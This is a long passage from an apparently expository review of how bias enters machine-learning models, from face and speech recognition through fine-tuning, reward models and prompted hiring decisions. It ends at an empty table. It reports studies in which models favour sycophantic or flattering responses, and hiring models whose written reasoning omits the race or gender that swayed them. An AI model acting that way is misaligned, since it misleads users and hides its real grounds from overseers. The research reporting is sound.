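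The photographs could also have carried less information about darker faces, because default camera settings often expose lighter skin better. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African parliament, whose photographs had high resolution and consistent lighting. Error rates were still between 23.8% and 36.0% for darker-skinned women, and at most 1.6% for lighter-skinned people. Differences in photo quality between countries therefore don't explain the gap. However, the networks may have encoded darker faces badly, and the test can't show whether more training examples would have fixed that.

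The Face++ results suggest that the classification threshold may also contribute. A service that tended to call darker faces male would make many errors on darker-skinned women and very few on darker-skinned men. Changing the threshold could move some errors from one group to the other. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised the companies for not letting users adjust it.

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues came closer to finding the source of the bias in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020). They ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number spoken, averaged 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers.

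Speech recognition typically combines an acoustic model, which processes sounds, with a language model, which predicts likely words. The researchers found little sign that the language model was responsible. The services' vocabularies covered 98–99% of the words each group used. Three public language models, used as substitutes for the companies' private ones, predicted the Black speakers' words better on average. These models did worse on some grammar typical of African American English, such as "he a pastor", but the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words, which made prediction easier.

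Koenecke and colleagues then compared 206 pairs of short phrases in which a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said the same words. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers. Microsoft's system, for instance, had an error rate of 0.13 for Black speakers and 0.07 for white speakers. Since the words were identical, the gap had to come from how the systems processed the sound.

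The researchers think the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in training, though they did not test this by retraining a system. If they are right, that shortage caused the poor encoding. In a network that learns its own features, the first fault may lead to the second, and more recordings could fix both. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so regional accents may explain part of the gap. But errors rose with the number of dialect features in a person's speech, which suggests that dialect mattered.

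### Correct labels in a skewed sample

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019), Wang, Qinami and colleagues separated sampling from group encoding in an artificial experiment. They took 50,000 correctly labelled images of ten kinds of object. For five kinds, they made 95% of the training images colour and the rest greyscale, and for the other five they reversed the proportions. Colour and greyscale images were equally common overall, so neither "group" was underrepresented.

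A network trained on this set correctly identified 89.0% of colour test images, while one trained only on greyscale images identified 93.0%. The first network had learned to use colour as a clue to the object, so it too often predicted the five kinds of object that appeared mostly in colour in the training set.

Wang and colleagues also trained a network only on colour images, so it could not learn any link between colour and object. A simple classifier using the network's internal features could still distinguish colour images from greyscale ones 82% of the time. A network can therefore encode group without a skewed sample, but training on a skewed sample encourages it to rely on that encoding. This resembles the earlier interaction between label bias and group encoding, except that here every label is correct.

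### Can the learner add bias of its own?

A model's predictions can also be more skewed than its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues called this bias amplification in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017). They trained a model to identify the activity in a picture and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. Across all activities, the share of the more common gender rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and by 7.2 points where it was already above 70%.

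This can happen without any wrong labels. Suppose the cook's gender is clear in half of the pictures and the other half give no visual evidence of it. In the unclear pictures, "woman" is right about two-thirds of the time, so the model always predicts it. As a result, it predicts men in only about 16.5% of all the pictures. Its underlying probabilities could still be perfectly accurate, because the extra skew comes from turning a probability of 67% into a definite answer every time.

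In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) argues that developers' choices about a model can cause harm, as well as bias in the dataset. For example, the length of training can affect accuracy for underrepresented groups. Hooker adds that changing such choices may be easier than collecting comprehensive data.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) provide evidence for both this objection and the main reply to it in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They divided images into two artificial groups by inverting some of them, and controlled how strongly inversion correlated with the correct label. The models consistently amplified a partial correlation, but there was no amplification when inversion and label were uncorrelated. So the reply to Hooker is that the learner only exaggerates a pattern already in the data.

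On the same data, however, very small and very large networks amplified the correlation more than medium-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can use it as an extra clue to make more confident predictions. Amplification also depended on the strength of regularisation, a penalty on complicated models. The setting with the least amplification was not the most accurate, so a developer who chose the model by accuracy alone would have accepted more bias than necessary.

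Early in training, networks heavily amplified the correlation between group and class when the group was easier to recognise, and weakened it when the class was easier. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) reports a related pattern in photographs, where models that used gender to predict other attributes amplified bias more when the person took up more of the picture.

The reply to Hooker is weaker than it appears, because the absence of amplification in uncorrelated data follows partly from the definition. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) points out that amplification multiplies an existing bias in the data, so there is nothing to amplify when that bias is zero. Other disparities can still arise. The paper cites experiments in which a model became biased simply because one group's data were more spread out, or further from the overall average, than the other's.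 Another example is Chen and colleagues' statistical bias, which can arise when a model is flexible enough for one group but too simple for the other.

Even where the reply is correct, it doesn't support blaming the labels. The pictures of cooks showed more women than men, and annotators could record this correctly. Relabelling the pictures would leave the correlation in place, but changing the sample, the model or the rule for choosing an answer could reduce the amplification.

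## Does bias in a pretrained model survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning makes it easier to study labels and representations separately, because the representation comes mainly from the pretraining data and the labels come from the task data. Researchers can change either the pretrained model or the task data while keeping the other fixed, then see which change reduces the fine-tuned classifier's bias.

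Bias from the labels is easiest to separate from bias in the input representations when the pretrained layers stay frozen. Many developers train every layer instead, so the task data may overwrite a bias from pretraining.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

Much of the early work was on word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, or vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles. Adding and subtracting vectors can complete analogies. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The same steps applied to "computer programmer" give a vector close to "homemaker".

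The researchers took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", and found that a single direction $g$ accounted for most of the difference within the pairs. For each word that ought to be neutral, they removed the part of its vector $w$ that lay along $g$ and rescaled the rest to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w-(w\cdot g)\,g\rVert}.$$

A further step made both words in a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally close to every neutral word. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the correction and 6% after it. The corrected embedding did about as well as the original on standard tests of word meaning.

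Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the gender information remained in the word vectors after the correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". They took the 1,000 neutral words that had leaned most strongly towards either gender and used an algorithm to group them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the leanings of others with 88.9% accuracy.

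So a résumé classifier could still learn to favour words that men tend to use. But Gonen and Goldberg did not train one, so they did not test whether it would.

### Do biased embeddings make biased classifiers?

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether bias in embeddings correlates with bias in the task models trained on them. They varied the bias in the embeddings and measured it with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks, for example, whether male words lie closer than female words to words about careers. They then trained models on these embeddings to detect hate speech in English and Spanish, and to work out which person an English pronoun refers to.

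Across hundreds of models, WEAT scores for the embeddings had no general relationship with bias in the downstream tasks. The clearest exception was a moderate correlation in the pronoun task for word2vec embeddings. That task and WEAT both use common career words, so they were measuring nearly the same thing.

The embeddings stayed frozen, so the task training cannot have overwritten their bias. More likely, WEAT often measures the wrong associations for the task. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the comparison using words from the task datasets. They found moderate to high correlations with some measures of task bias, and little or none with others.

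One result in the original experiments suggests that the representation did matter. With unmodified word2vec embeddings, the English hate speech detector's precision (the share of its flags that were right) was 4 points lower for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women. With fastText, another type of embedding, it was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men. Changing the embedding reversed the gap even though the labels were the same. A weak correlation with WEAT is therefore poor evidence that representations have no effect.

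### Biographies and toxic comments

Modern language models compute a word's representation from its context, and developers usually train all the model's layers when fine-tuning it for a new task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, examined whether bias survives fine-tuning. They coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the theory that stereotypes a language model acquires in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour after fine-tuning.

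They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on two tasks:

- Predicting which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography. The dataset had over 400,000 biographies, with the pronouns removed. The bias measure compared true positive rates for people whose biographies had used "she" and "he".
- Predicting whether a comment on Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic, from just under 130,000 labelled comments. The bias measure was how often the model wrongly flagged harmless comments containing each of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

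They also measured the pretrained model's own bias. For occupations, they compared how likely the model was to put "she" or "he" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon". For identity terms, they had the model finish sentences about a group and scored how negative the completions were.

The researchers then altered the pretrained model before fine-tuning. They added random noise to its word embeddings, replaced all its weights with random ones (which amounts to skipping pretraining), or applied a debiasing algorithm that subtracts a gender component, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. In separate runs, they altered the task data by balancing the number of "she" and "he" biographies within each occupation or deleting comments that contained identity terms.

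The table shows how closely the pattern of bias across occupations or terms matched that of the ordinary fine-tuned model. A correlation of 1 means the pattern did not change.

| Change | Occupations | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Uniform noise in the embeddings | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise in the embeddings | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Debiasing at 50 times the standard strength | 0.96 | – |
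| Balanced pronouns in the task data | 0.94 | – |
| All mentions of identity terms deleted | – | 0.93 |
| All mentions deleted and no pretraining | – | 0.09 |

Changing the pretrained model had little effect on bias in the occupation task. However strongly the researchers applied the debiasing algorithm, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay". The result without pretraining is hard to interpret because that model was only 67% accurate, compared with 94% for the ordinary pretrained model.

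The correlations in the table measure whether the same groups fare worst, not how much worse, so overall bias could have fallen somewhat even where the correlation is high.

Steed and colleagues next used regression to compare two possible predictors of the classifier's bias, the pretrained model's bias and a simple statistic from the task data. For occupations, that statistic was the share of biographies that used "she". For toxicity, it was how often annotators had labelled comments mentioning a given term as toxic.

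In the ordinary model, the pretrained bias alone explained about 3% of the variation in the occupation task, and adding the share of "she" biographies raised this to 50%. In the toxicity task, the figure rose from 7% to 29%. Across all the pretrained versions, a 10-point increase in the share of "she" biographies went with a 6.5% rise in women's true positive rate relative to men's. A 10-point increase in the share of toxic mentions went with a 6.3% rise in false positives. A large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations went with a 3.7% rise in false positives.

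These results favour the task data over pretraining, though most of the variation in the toxicity task remained unexplained.

### Why changing the task data did not help

Balancing the task data had almost no effect on the pretrained model's bias, which suggests that the task data were not the whole cause. Even after the researchers deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term, the model was biased against largely the same terms as before. It had probably learned from web text that people often use "gay" as an insult.

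Without pretraining, deleting all the mentions removed the usual pattern, but a few mentions in the task data brought it back. Either pretraining or the task data alone seems to have been enough to teach the model the association, so removing just one did fairly little, which could make both look unimportant. In the admissions experiment, by contrast, removing either label bias or gender encoding would eliminate their joint effect.

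This qualifies the view that bias comes mainly from labels, and so does the kind of bias the regressions measured. In the occupation task, they used the share of biographies in each occupation that used "she". That correlation between gender and occupation would exist even if every label were right, and there is no obvious reason to think the dataset misrecords women's jobs more often than men's. In the toxicity task, the share of mentions labelled toxic reflects both real abuse and annotators' mistakes. "Bias in the task data" can therefore mean correlations, uneven sampling or wrong labels, and Steed and colleagues did not correct any labels.

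When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a larger version of RoBERTa on tweets with corrected labels, the gap between Black and white authors narrowed by about a third. This is direct evidence that wrong labels matter in a fine-tuned model. The regressions are not direct evidence of this, although people could easily cite them as if they were.

### When correct task data leave a bias in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain how a pretrained bias can survive training on clean data. In a simple linear classifier with weights $w$, learning from an example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ changes the weights by

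$$-\eta\,\big(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $\sigma(w\cdot x_i)$ is the predicted probability and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose the pretrained model responds strongly to a feature, represented by a direction $v$, that never appears in the task data. Then $v\cdot x_i=0$ for every example, so $v\cdot w$ never changes. The label affects only how far the weights move along $x_i$. Even perfect labels would leave the model's response to the missing feature exactly as it was.

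To test whether bias survives fine-tuning in image networks, the researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They pretrained a network on the altered dataset and fine-tuned it on other datasets without the square. Adding the square to test images then caused more errors in this network than in one pretrained on clean data. The effect was weaker when they fine-tuned all the layers, and several other network designs seemed to resist it in that case.

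They also tried to counteract the bias by adding the square to task images of every class at random. This worked when they trained all the layers, but only partly when they trained just the last one.

Salman and colleagues tested a more realistic bias, using faces. They pretrained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. They then fine-tuned it for the same task on 2,500 new faces from each of the four groups. Even when they fine-tuned every layer, the network still relied on gender more than one with balanced pretraining did. The labels and sampling of the fine-tuning data could not have caused this difference.

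Ordinary ImageNet models passed on biases too. ImageNet has a category for chain-link fences, but CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, does not. When the researchers laid a fence pattern over CIFAR-10 pictures, models pretrained on ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular answers, while models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

### Correcting a model before fine-tuning

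If a bias can survive fine-tuning, a correction might too. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested this in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They trained RoBERTa on one labelled dataset while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim" or "black". They then discarded the final predictor and fine-tuned the rest of the network on a different dataset, with no further correction.

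They used hate speech data from two websites, Gab and Stormfront. The table shows how often the resulting models wrongly flagged sentences from New York Times articles that mentioned a group harmlessly.

| Training | Model for Gab posts | Model for Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset only | 27.9% | 26.9% |
| Other dataset first, no correction | 33.3% | 23.0% |
| Other dataset first, with correction | 24.7% | 18.8% |
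| Correction during training on the final dataset | 18.8% | 16.3% |

Comparing the second and third rows separates the effect of the correction from that of extra training. The improvement on Stormfront was clear, since repeated runs typically varied by only about one point. On Gab they varied by 5 to 11 points, so the difference there could be due to chance. Correcting the final model directly gave the lowest averages.

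The correction did not always reduce bias below the level produced by ordinary fine-tuning. In the pronoun task, ordinary fine-tuning produced a gap of 8.0 points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Training on occupations first raised the gap to 10.5, and correcting that earlier stage lowered it only to 9.3.

Jin and colleagues may have gotten different results from Steed and colleagues because they corrected their models differently. Steed and colleagues subtracted a component from the embeddings. Jin and colleagues trained the whole network on a related task until it relied less on the sensitive words, which left less for later training to undo. Steed and colleagues consider the two findings compatible because Jin and colleagues' correction, which carried over, was itself a form of fine-tuning.

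### Can the amount and balance of task data explain the differences?

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, found that whether bias survives fine-tuning depends on the task. They trained one image network to classify people's gender, and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs to detect each of 11 other features, and measured bias by comparing false positive rates for women and men. The gender network ended up more biased than all three others for four features (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), but not for the other seven.

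The pretrained bias had more effect when the feature correlated strongly with gender in the task data, and when the feature was harder to recognise than gender. This effect faded as the researchers added photographs. The choice of starting network stopped affecting the gender gap at about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Changing the balance of the photographs reduced the bias faster. In one version of the eye-bag task, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. Raising that share to 30% in the training data, but not in the test data, cut the gap in false positive rates from 0.46 to 0.27 for MoCo, a popular pretrained network. The AUC stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the gap was 0.05 and the AUC was 0.85. Giving existing photographs different weights, instead of collecting new ones, reduced the gap less.

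Wang and Russakovsky found something similar for underrepresentation. They fine-tuned networks on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a geographically diverse collection. A network pretrained on ImageNet scored 8.4% on other Dollar Street pictures, and one pretrained on a more diverse collection scored 13.1%. Doubling the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more pictures, raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%. In this case, a slightly better fine-tuning dataset helped more than a better pretrained model.

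These results explain some of the disagreement. A pretrained bias is likely to survive fine-tuning on few examples and often fades with many balanced ones. But the number of examples matters only if they contain the relevant feature. The fence bias survived fine-tuning on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, far more than Wang and Russakovsky needed, because nothing in those pictures trained the network to ignore fences.

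Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That explanation fits the yellow-square result but not the face result, where the bias survived fine-tuning on 10,000 balanced examples with every layer free to change. Perhaps bias is harder to remove from a network that already uses gender to judge age than from one that has only learned to recognise gender, but the experiments don't settle this.

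The biographies don't fully fit either, since there were hundreds of thousands of them and balancing the pronouns barely reduced the bias. The model without pretraining showed nearly the same bias, so stereotypes inherited from pretraining are unlikely to be the main cause. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing the counts does not change how people write about men and women. If biographies of female surgeons give fewer clues to their occupation than those of male surgeons, the gap would be a difference in noise of the kind Chen and colleagues described, and equal numbers would not close it.

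*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) also found that both pretraining and fine-tuning affect bias. The study fine-tuned several pretrained models on several datasets of Bengali text labeled as positive or negative. The direction of gender bias often changed with the dataset, but the datasets could not account for all of the bias. Fine-tuning changed a model built for Bengali more easily than it changed a general multilingual one.

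### Image-text models and newer evidence

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested whether social bias in CLIP carries over to systems built on it. CLIP is a family of models that learn to match images with captions, and developers often use it to let a language model process pictures. The researchers measured social bias in 29 versions and chose ten with similar general accuracy. They connected each one to the same language model and trained only a small network between the two, leaving both models unchanged. The combined systems answered questions about images and wrote captions.

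Ramos and colleagues ran 28 tests of whether more biased CLIP models produced more biased systems, covering different tasks, bias measures and attributes such as gender and skin tone. They found no consistent pattern. The strongest rank correlation, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the finished system, was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

With only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also relied on differences between the models, so the correlation could have been zero even if all ten CLIP models had passed on the same stereotype to the same degree.

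A CLIP model's bias score also depended heavily on the pictures used to measure it. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on pictures containing guitars. A single score may therefore predict little about a model's bias on a new task. WEAT has a similar problem.

Ramos and colleagues offer another explanation, that training makes the models' representations converge. They compared which photographs each model represented as similar. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after the connecting network learned to fit CLIP's output to the language model. They conclude that bias in the original CLIP model becomes largely irrelevant. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the small remaining differences could include information about gender, and the models could have converged on a representation that is itself biased.

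Work from 2026 has not produced a general rule. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared ImageNet pretraining with training from scratch on seven datasets. Pretraining had mixed effects on the gaps between groups, but it improved overall performance, particularly benefited disadvantaged groups, and made no group worse off. A pretrained model can therefore inherit biases and still serve disadvantaged groups better than one trained from scratch. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, notes that researchers still can't predict which changes to the data would produce a desired behaviour.

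Corrections made in pretraining may be more useful when no fine-tuning follows. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a small model that makes predictions from tables was pretrained to predict labels while making it hard for a second predictor to recover a sensitive attribute such as race. It improved demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds across 132 new tasks, with competitive accuracy. The model reads each new task's labelled examples as part of its input and its weights stay fixed, so the task data cannot overwrite the correction. Adapting a language model with prompts alone also leaves its weights fixed, so harmful biases can persist, and *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that they do.

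## Where does bias come from in reward models and prompted language models?

Chat models learn mostly from text, examples of good responses, and judgements about which of two responses is better. These judgements can be biased like any other label. A reward model trained on them can also have biases from the pretrained language model it starts from.

### How preference judgements act as labels

Developers usually train a chat model in several stages after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples of good responses. The next stage uses a reward model, which learns from comparisons that people or other AI models make between responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

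The recorded label is the judge's choice, and the true target is which response is better by the developer's own standard. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Training minimises the log loss on the judges' choices. As with an ordinary classifier, the best scores therefore reproduce how often judges chose each response, whatever their reasons.

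Suppose two responses are equally good, but one flatters the user and judges choose it 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score it higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the chat model that training on these scores approximates:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big).$$

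Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors responses with higher reward, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the original model gives the two responses equally often, $\beta=1$ produces the judges' 60–40 split. At $\beta=5$, the model gives the flattering response 88% of the time. Strong training on a mildly biased reward can therefore produce a heavily biased model. Pretraining can also affect the result through both $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and the model from which developers built $r$.

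Real preference data contain such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a public dataset used to train many reward models. When only one response used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to add length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness, while changing little else. The five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices, but +0.36 with the choices of reward models trained on the dataset. The researchers suggest that the models exaggerate weak patterns in their labels.

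The measure may cause some of this exaggeration because it records which response scored higher but not by how much. If a reward model accurately learned a 54.4% preference for jargon, it would score the jargon version slightly higher every time, all else being equal. The image model that always guessed "woman" for an unclear picture of a cook exaggerated a pattern in the same way.

New labels could change the reward models' preferences without replacing the base model. The researchers added training pairs in which the rejected response contained one of the features. Disagreement between the models and people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for sycophancy and structure.

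### The same labels on different base models

Christian and colleagues tested whether the base model matters when the labels stay the same. They began with ten leading public reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each one 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had it score every item in its vocabulary as an answer.

Llama-based models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", higher than Gemma-based models did. Gemma-based models gave higher rankings to words that psychologists associate with communion, such as "love" and "family". The pattern reversed when the prompts asked about the worst thing ever.

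These preferences are relative. The ten highest-scoring answers from Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original pretrained Llama and Gemma models gave to these words, so it existed before anyone trained a reward model. To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained new reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing.

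The researchers also varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, using a second dataset. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and the source of the data made little difference. But when they tested Alibaba's Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, its gap from the other two models remained after 100,000 pairs. Another pair of reward models, based on Llama and Gemma, still differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base models' abilities and may have preserved their associations too.

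This experiment keeps the labels fixed and changes the starting representation, the reverse of a relabelling experiment. It gives good evidence that the base model matters, but Llama and Gemma differ in too many ways to say which difference is responsible. Training also updated only a small set of added weights, so training every weight might have closed the gap sooner.

The preference data probably contain little about whether freedom is greater than love. If so, little in the training would have changed that association, just as nothing in the CIFAR-10 pictures would have trained a network to ignore fences. The effect could be smaller for a question that the labels cover well.

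The experiment measures values, not discrimination between groups. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and the results don't show whether a Llama-based reward model would treat women and men differently.

### Adding gender bias to the labels

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested discrimination by adding gender bias to preference labels. In their main task, a language model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs. Women held at least 90% of the positions in one occupation and at most 10% in the other. The researchers varied only the person's name and pronouns.

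The labels came from the same language model that the researchers later fine-tuned. It chose the better recommendation according to Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Between 52% and 58% of these choices matched gender stereotypes, depending on the model. The researchers then changed each of the other choices to the stereotyped one with probability $q$, so that at $q=1$ every label favoured the stereotype.

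They compared two kinds of reward model:

- Five ordinary neural reward models, which read the text of the prompt and response and learned a score from it.
- A rubric-based reward, which added up scores on 89 criteria drawn from the constitution. Training set only the weight of each criterion.

One criterion measured whether the response would change if the prompt left out the person's identity. It could show that gender had affected a recommendation, but not which gender had benefited. The criterion therefore could not directly favour stereotyped recommendations, whatever its weight.

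Each reward model picked responses for 2,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a language model on its picks. They tested each fine-tuned model on about 200 new job cases and on 100 pairs of films, where men had rated one film more favourably and women the other. A model that ignored the person's name would match the stereotype half the time.

With ordinary reward models, the share of stereotyped job recommendations rose substantially as $q$ increased. Film recommendations also became more stereotyped, although nobody had altered the film labels. With the rubric, both shares changed little. The results were similar for all three language models tested, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The rubric result fits the earlier product formula, because biased labels have little effect when the rubric barely encodes which gender benefits.

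The training data gave the rubric an advantage, however. The ordinary reward models trained on 400 job pairs with altered labels, while Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric's weights to 200 of those pairs and 600 unaltered rankings on other subjects. The unaltered rankings probably limited the influence of the biased labels, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the representation. The reward models also chose from fixed sets of responses, whereas a chat model that could search freely for high scores might find other criteria that correlate with stereotypes.

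The same study also found a label bias that nobody had added. The constitution discourages sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But fitting the rubric to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight, so the reward encouraged it. The weight was near zero for Qwen's choices and negative for GPT-OSS's. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same incentive without any visible sign.

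The researchers trained new chat models with a reward that penalised sycophancy. They had each model rate the same piece of writing for a user who said they liked it and for one who said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings. The difference also shrank for written arguments, although the training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the scores for sycophancy were imprecise.

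A positive weight on sycophancy suggests label bias, but it could also reflect omitted-variable bias if sycophantic responses tended to have some good quality that the rubric left out.

### When a prompt replaces the task labels

People often use a chat model for a new task by describing the task in a prompt. There are no task labels, so any bias must come from the model's earlier training, the prompt, or an interaction between them.

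*Bias after Prompting* tested four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families on 3,160 sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. The researchers measured how often a model linked the pronoun to each occupation and subtracted the rate for female pronouns from the rate for male ones. They did this first with the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, then with its answers to a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

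This correlation is much higher than those in the fine-tuning studies, but the two tests were also much more alike, since both used the same sentences, model and measure of bias. In the larger Llama model, the average bias still fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with the multiple-choice prompt, although the pattern hardly changed. The researchers make no claim about causes.

Worked examples in a prompt act somewhat like task labels. The smaller Llama model's average bias was 27.8% with no examples, 30.6% with 100 examples that matched gender stereotypes, and 20.6% with 100 that contradicted them. The pattern of bias across occupations stayed nearly the same with either set of examples.

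Adding invented statements, such as that most drummers are women, reduced the bias to 9.3%. But no debiasing prompt worked consistently across the models, tasks and groups tested.

### Editing race and gender inside a hiring model

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied prompted models that decided which candidates to interview. They used real résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to signal race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

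With simple prompts, the models showed little bias. Adding a company's name, location and culture description to the prompt created gaps in interview rates that consistently favoured Black and female candidates. For example, one Mistral model's racial gap rose from 2% to 11%. Removing language about diversity from the company description did not remove the bias. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision.

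The researchers then edited the internal representations of four open models. They took an existing set of invented decision scenarios and averaged a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, separately for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after rescaling, gave a direction $u$ for race or gender. They then changed each activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - (v\cdot u-b)\,u,$$

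where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. This gives every candidate the same position along that direction. The researchers made the edit at every layer and every word or word fragment.

The edit usually reduced bias to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It also worked when the only sign of race in a résumé was the applicant's college, such as Howard University, a historically Black institution. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

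### Does a successful edit show what caused the bias?

Karvonen and Marks give good evidence that the bias depended on information along the edited directions. That information could still have been accurate. Suppose two hiring models recognise race from names equally well. One learned from fair decisions and ignores race, while the other learned from decisions that favoured one group. The edit would remove the second model's bias and leave the first model's decisions unchanged. But both models could represent race identically, in which case their difference in bias would come entirely from the labels. In the product formula, the edit brings the encoding term close to zero, just as redacting the admissions files did from outside the model.

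The effect of the company description suggests that the bias passed through the representation of race but didn't start there. The names on the résumés were the same with and without the description, so the model could presumably recognise race either way, and the description seems to have changed how race affected the decision. But it could also have changed how the model represented race. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work in which edits to race representations worked poorly with new prompt formats.

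The edited direction may also contain more than race. If a model associates one group with competence, the difference between the groups' average activations could include that association. The edit would then remove some representation bias too. But it couldn't show whether the model learned the association from pretraining text, examples of good responses or preference labels. Comparing the model before and after each stage of training gives better evidence of the source.

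### Which stage of training introduced the hiring bias?

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on hiring decisions for 177 occupations, using profiles that stated qualifications and demographic details. The models included ten pairs, each made up of a pretrained model and the same model after post-training (supervised fine-tuning and everything after it).

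| Candidates | Selection rate compared with otherwise identical candidates | Change in that ratio due to post-training |
|---|---|---|
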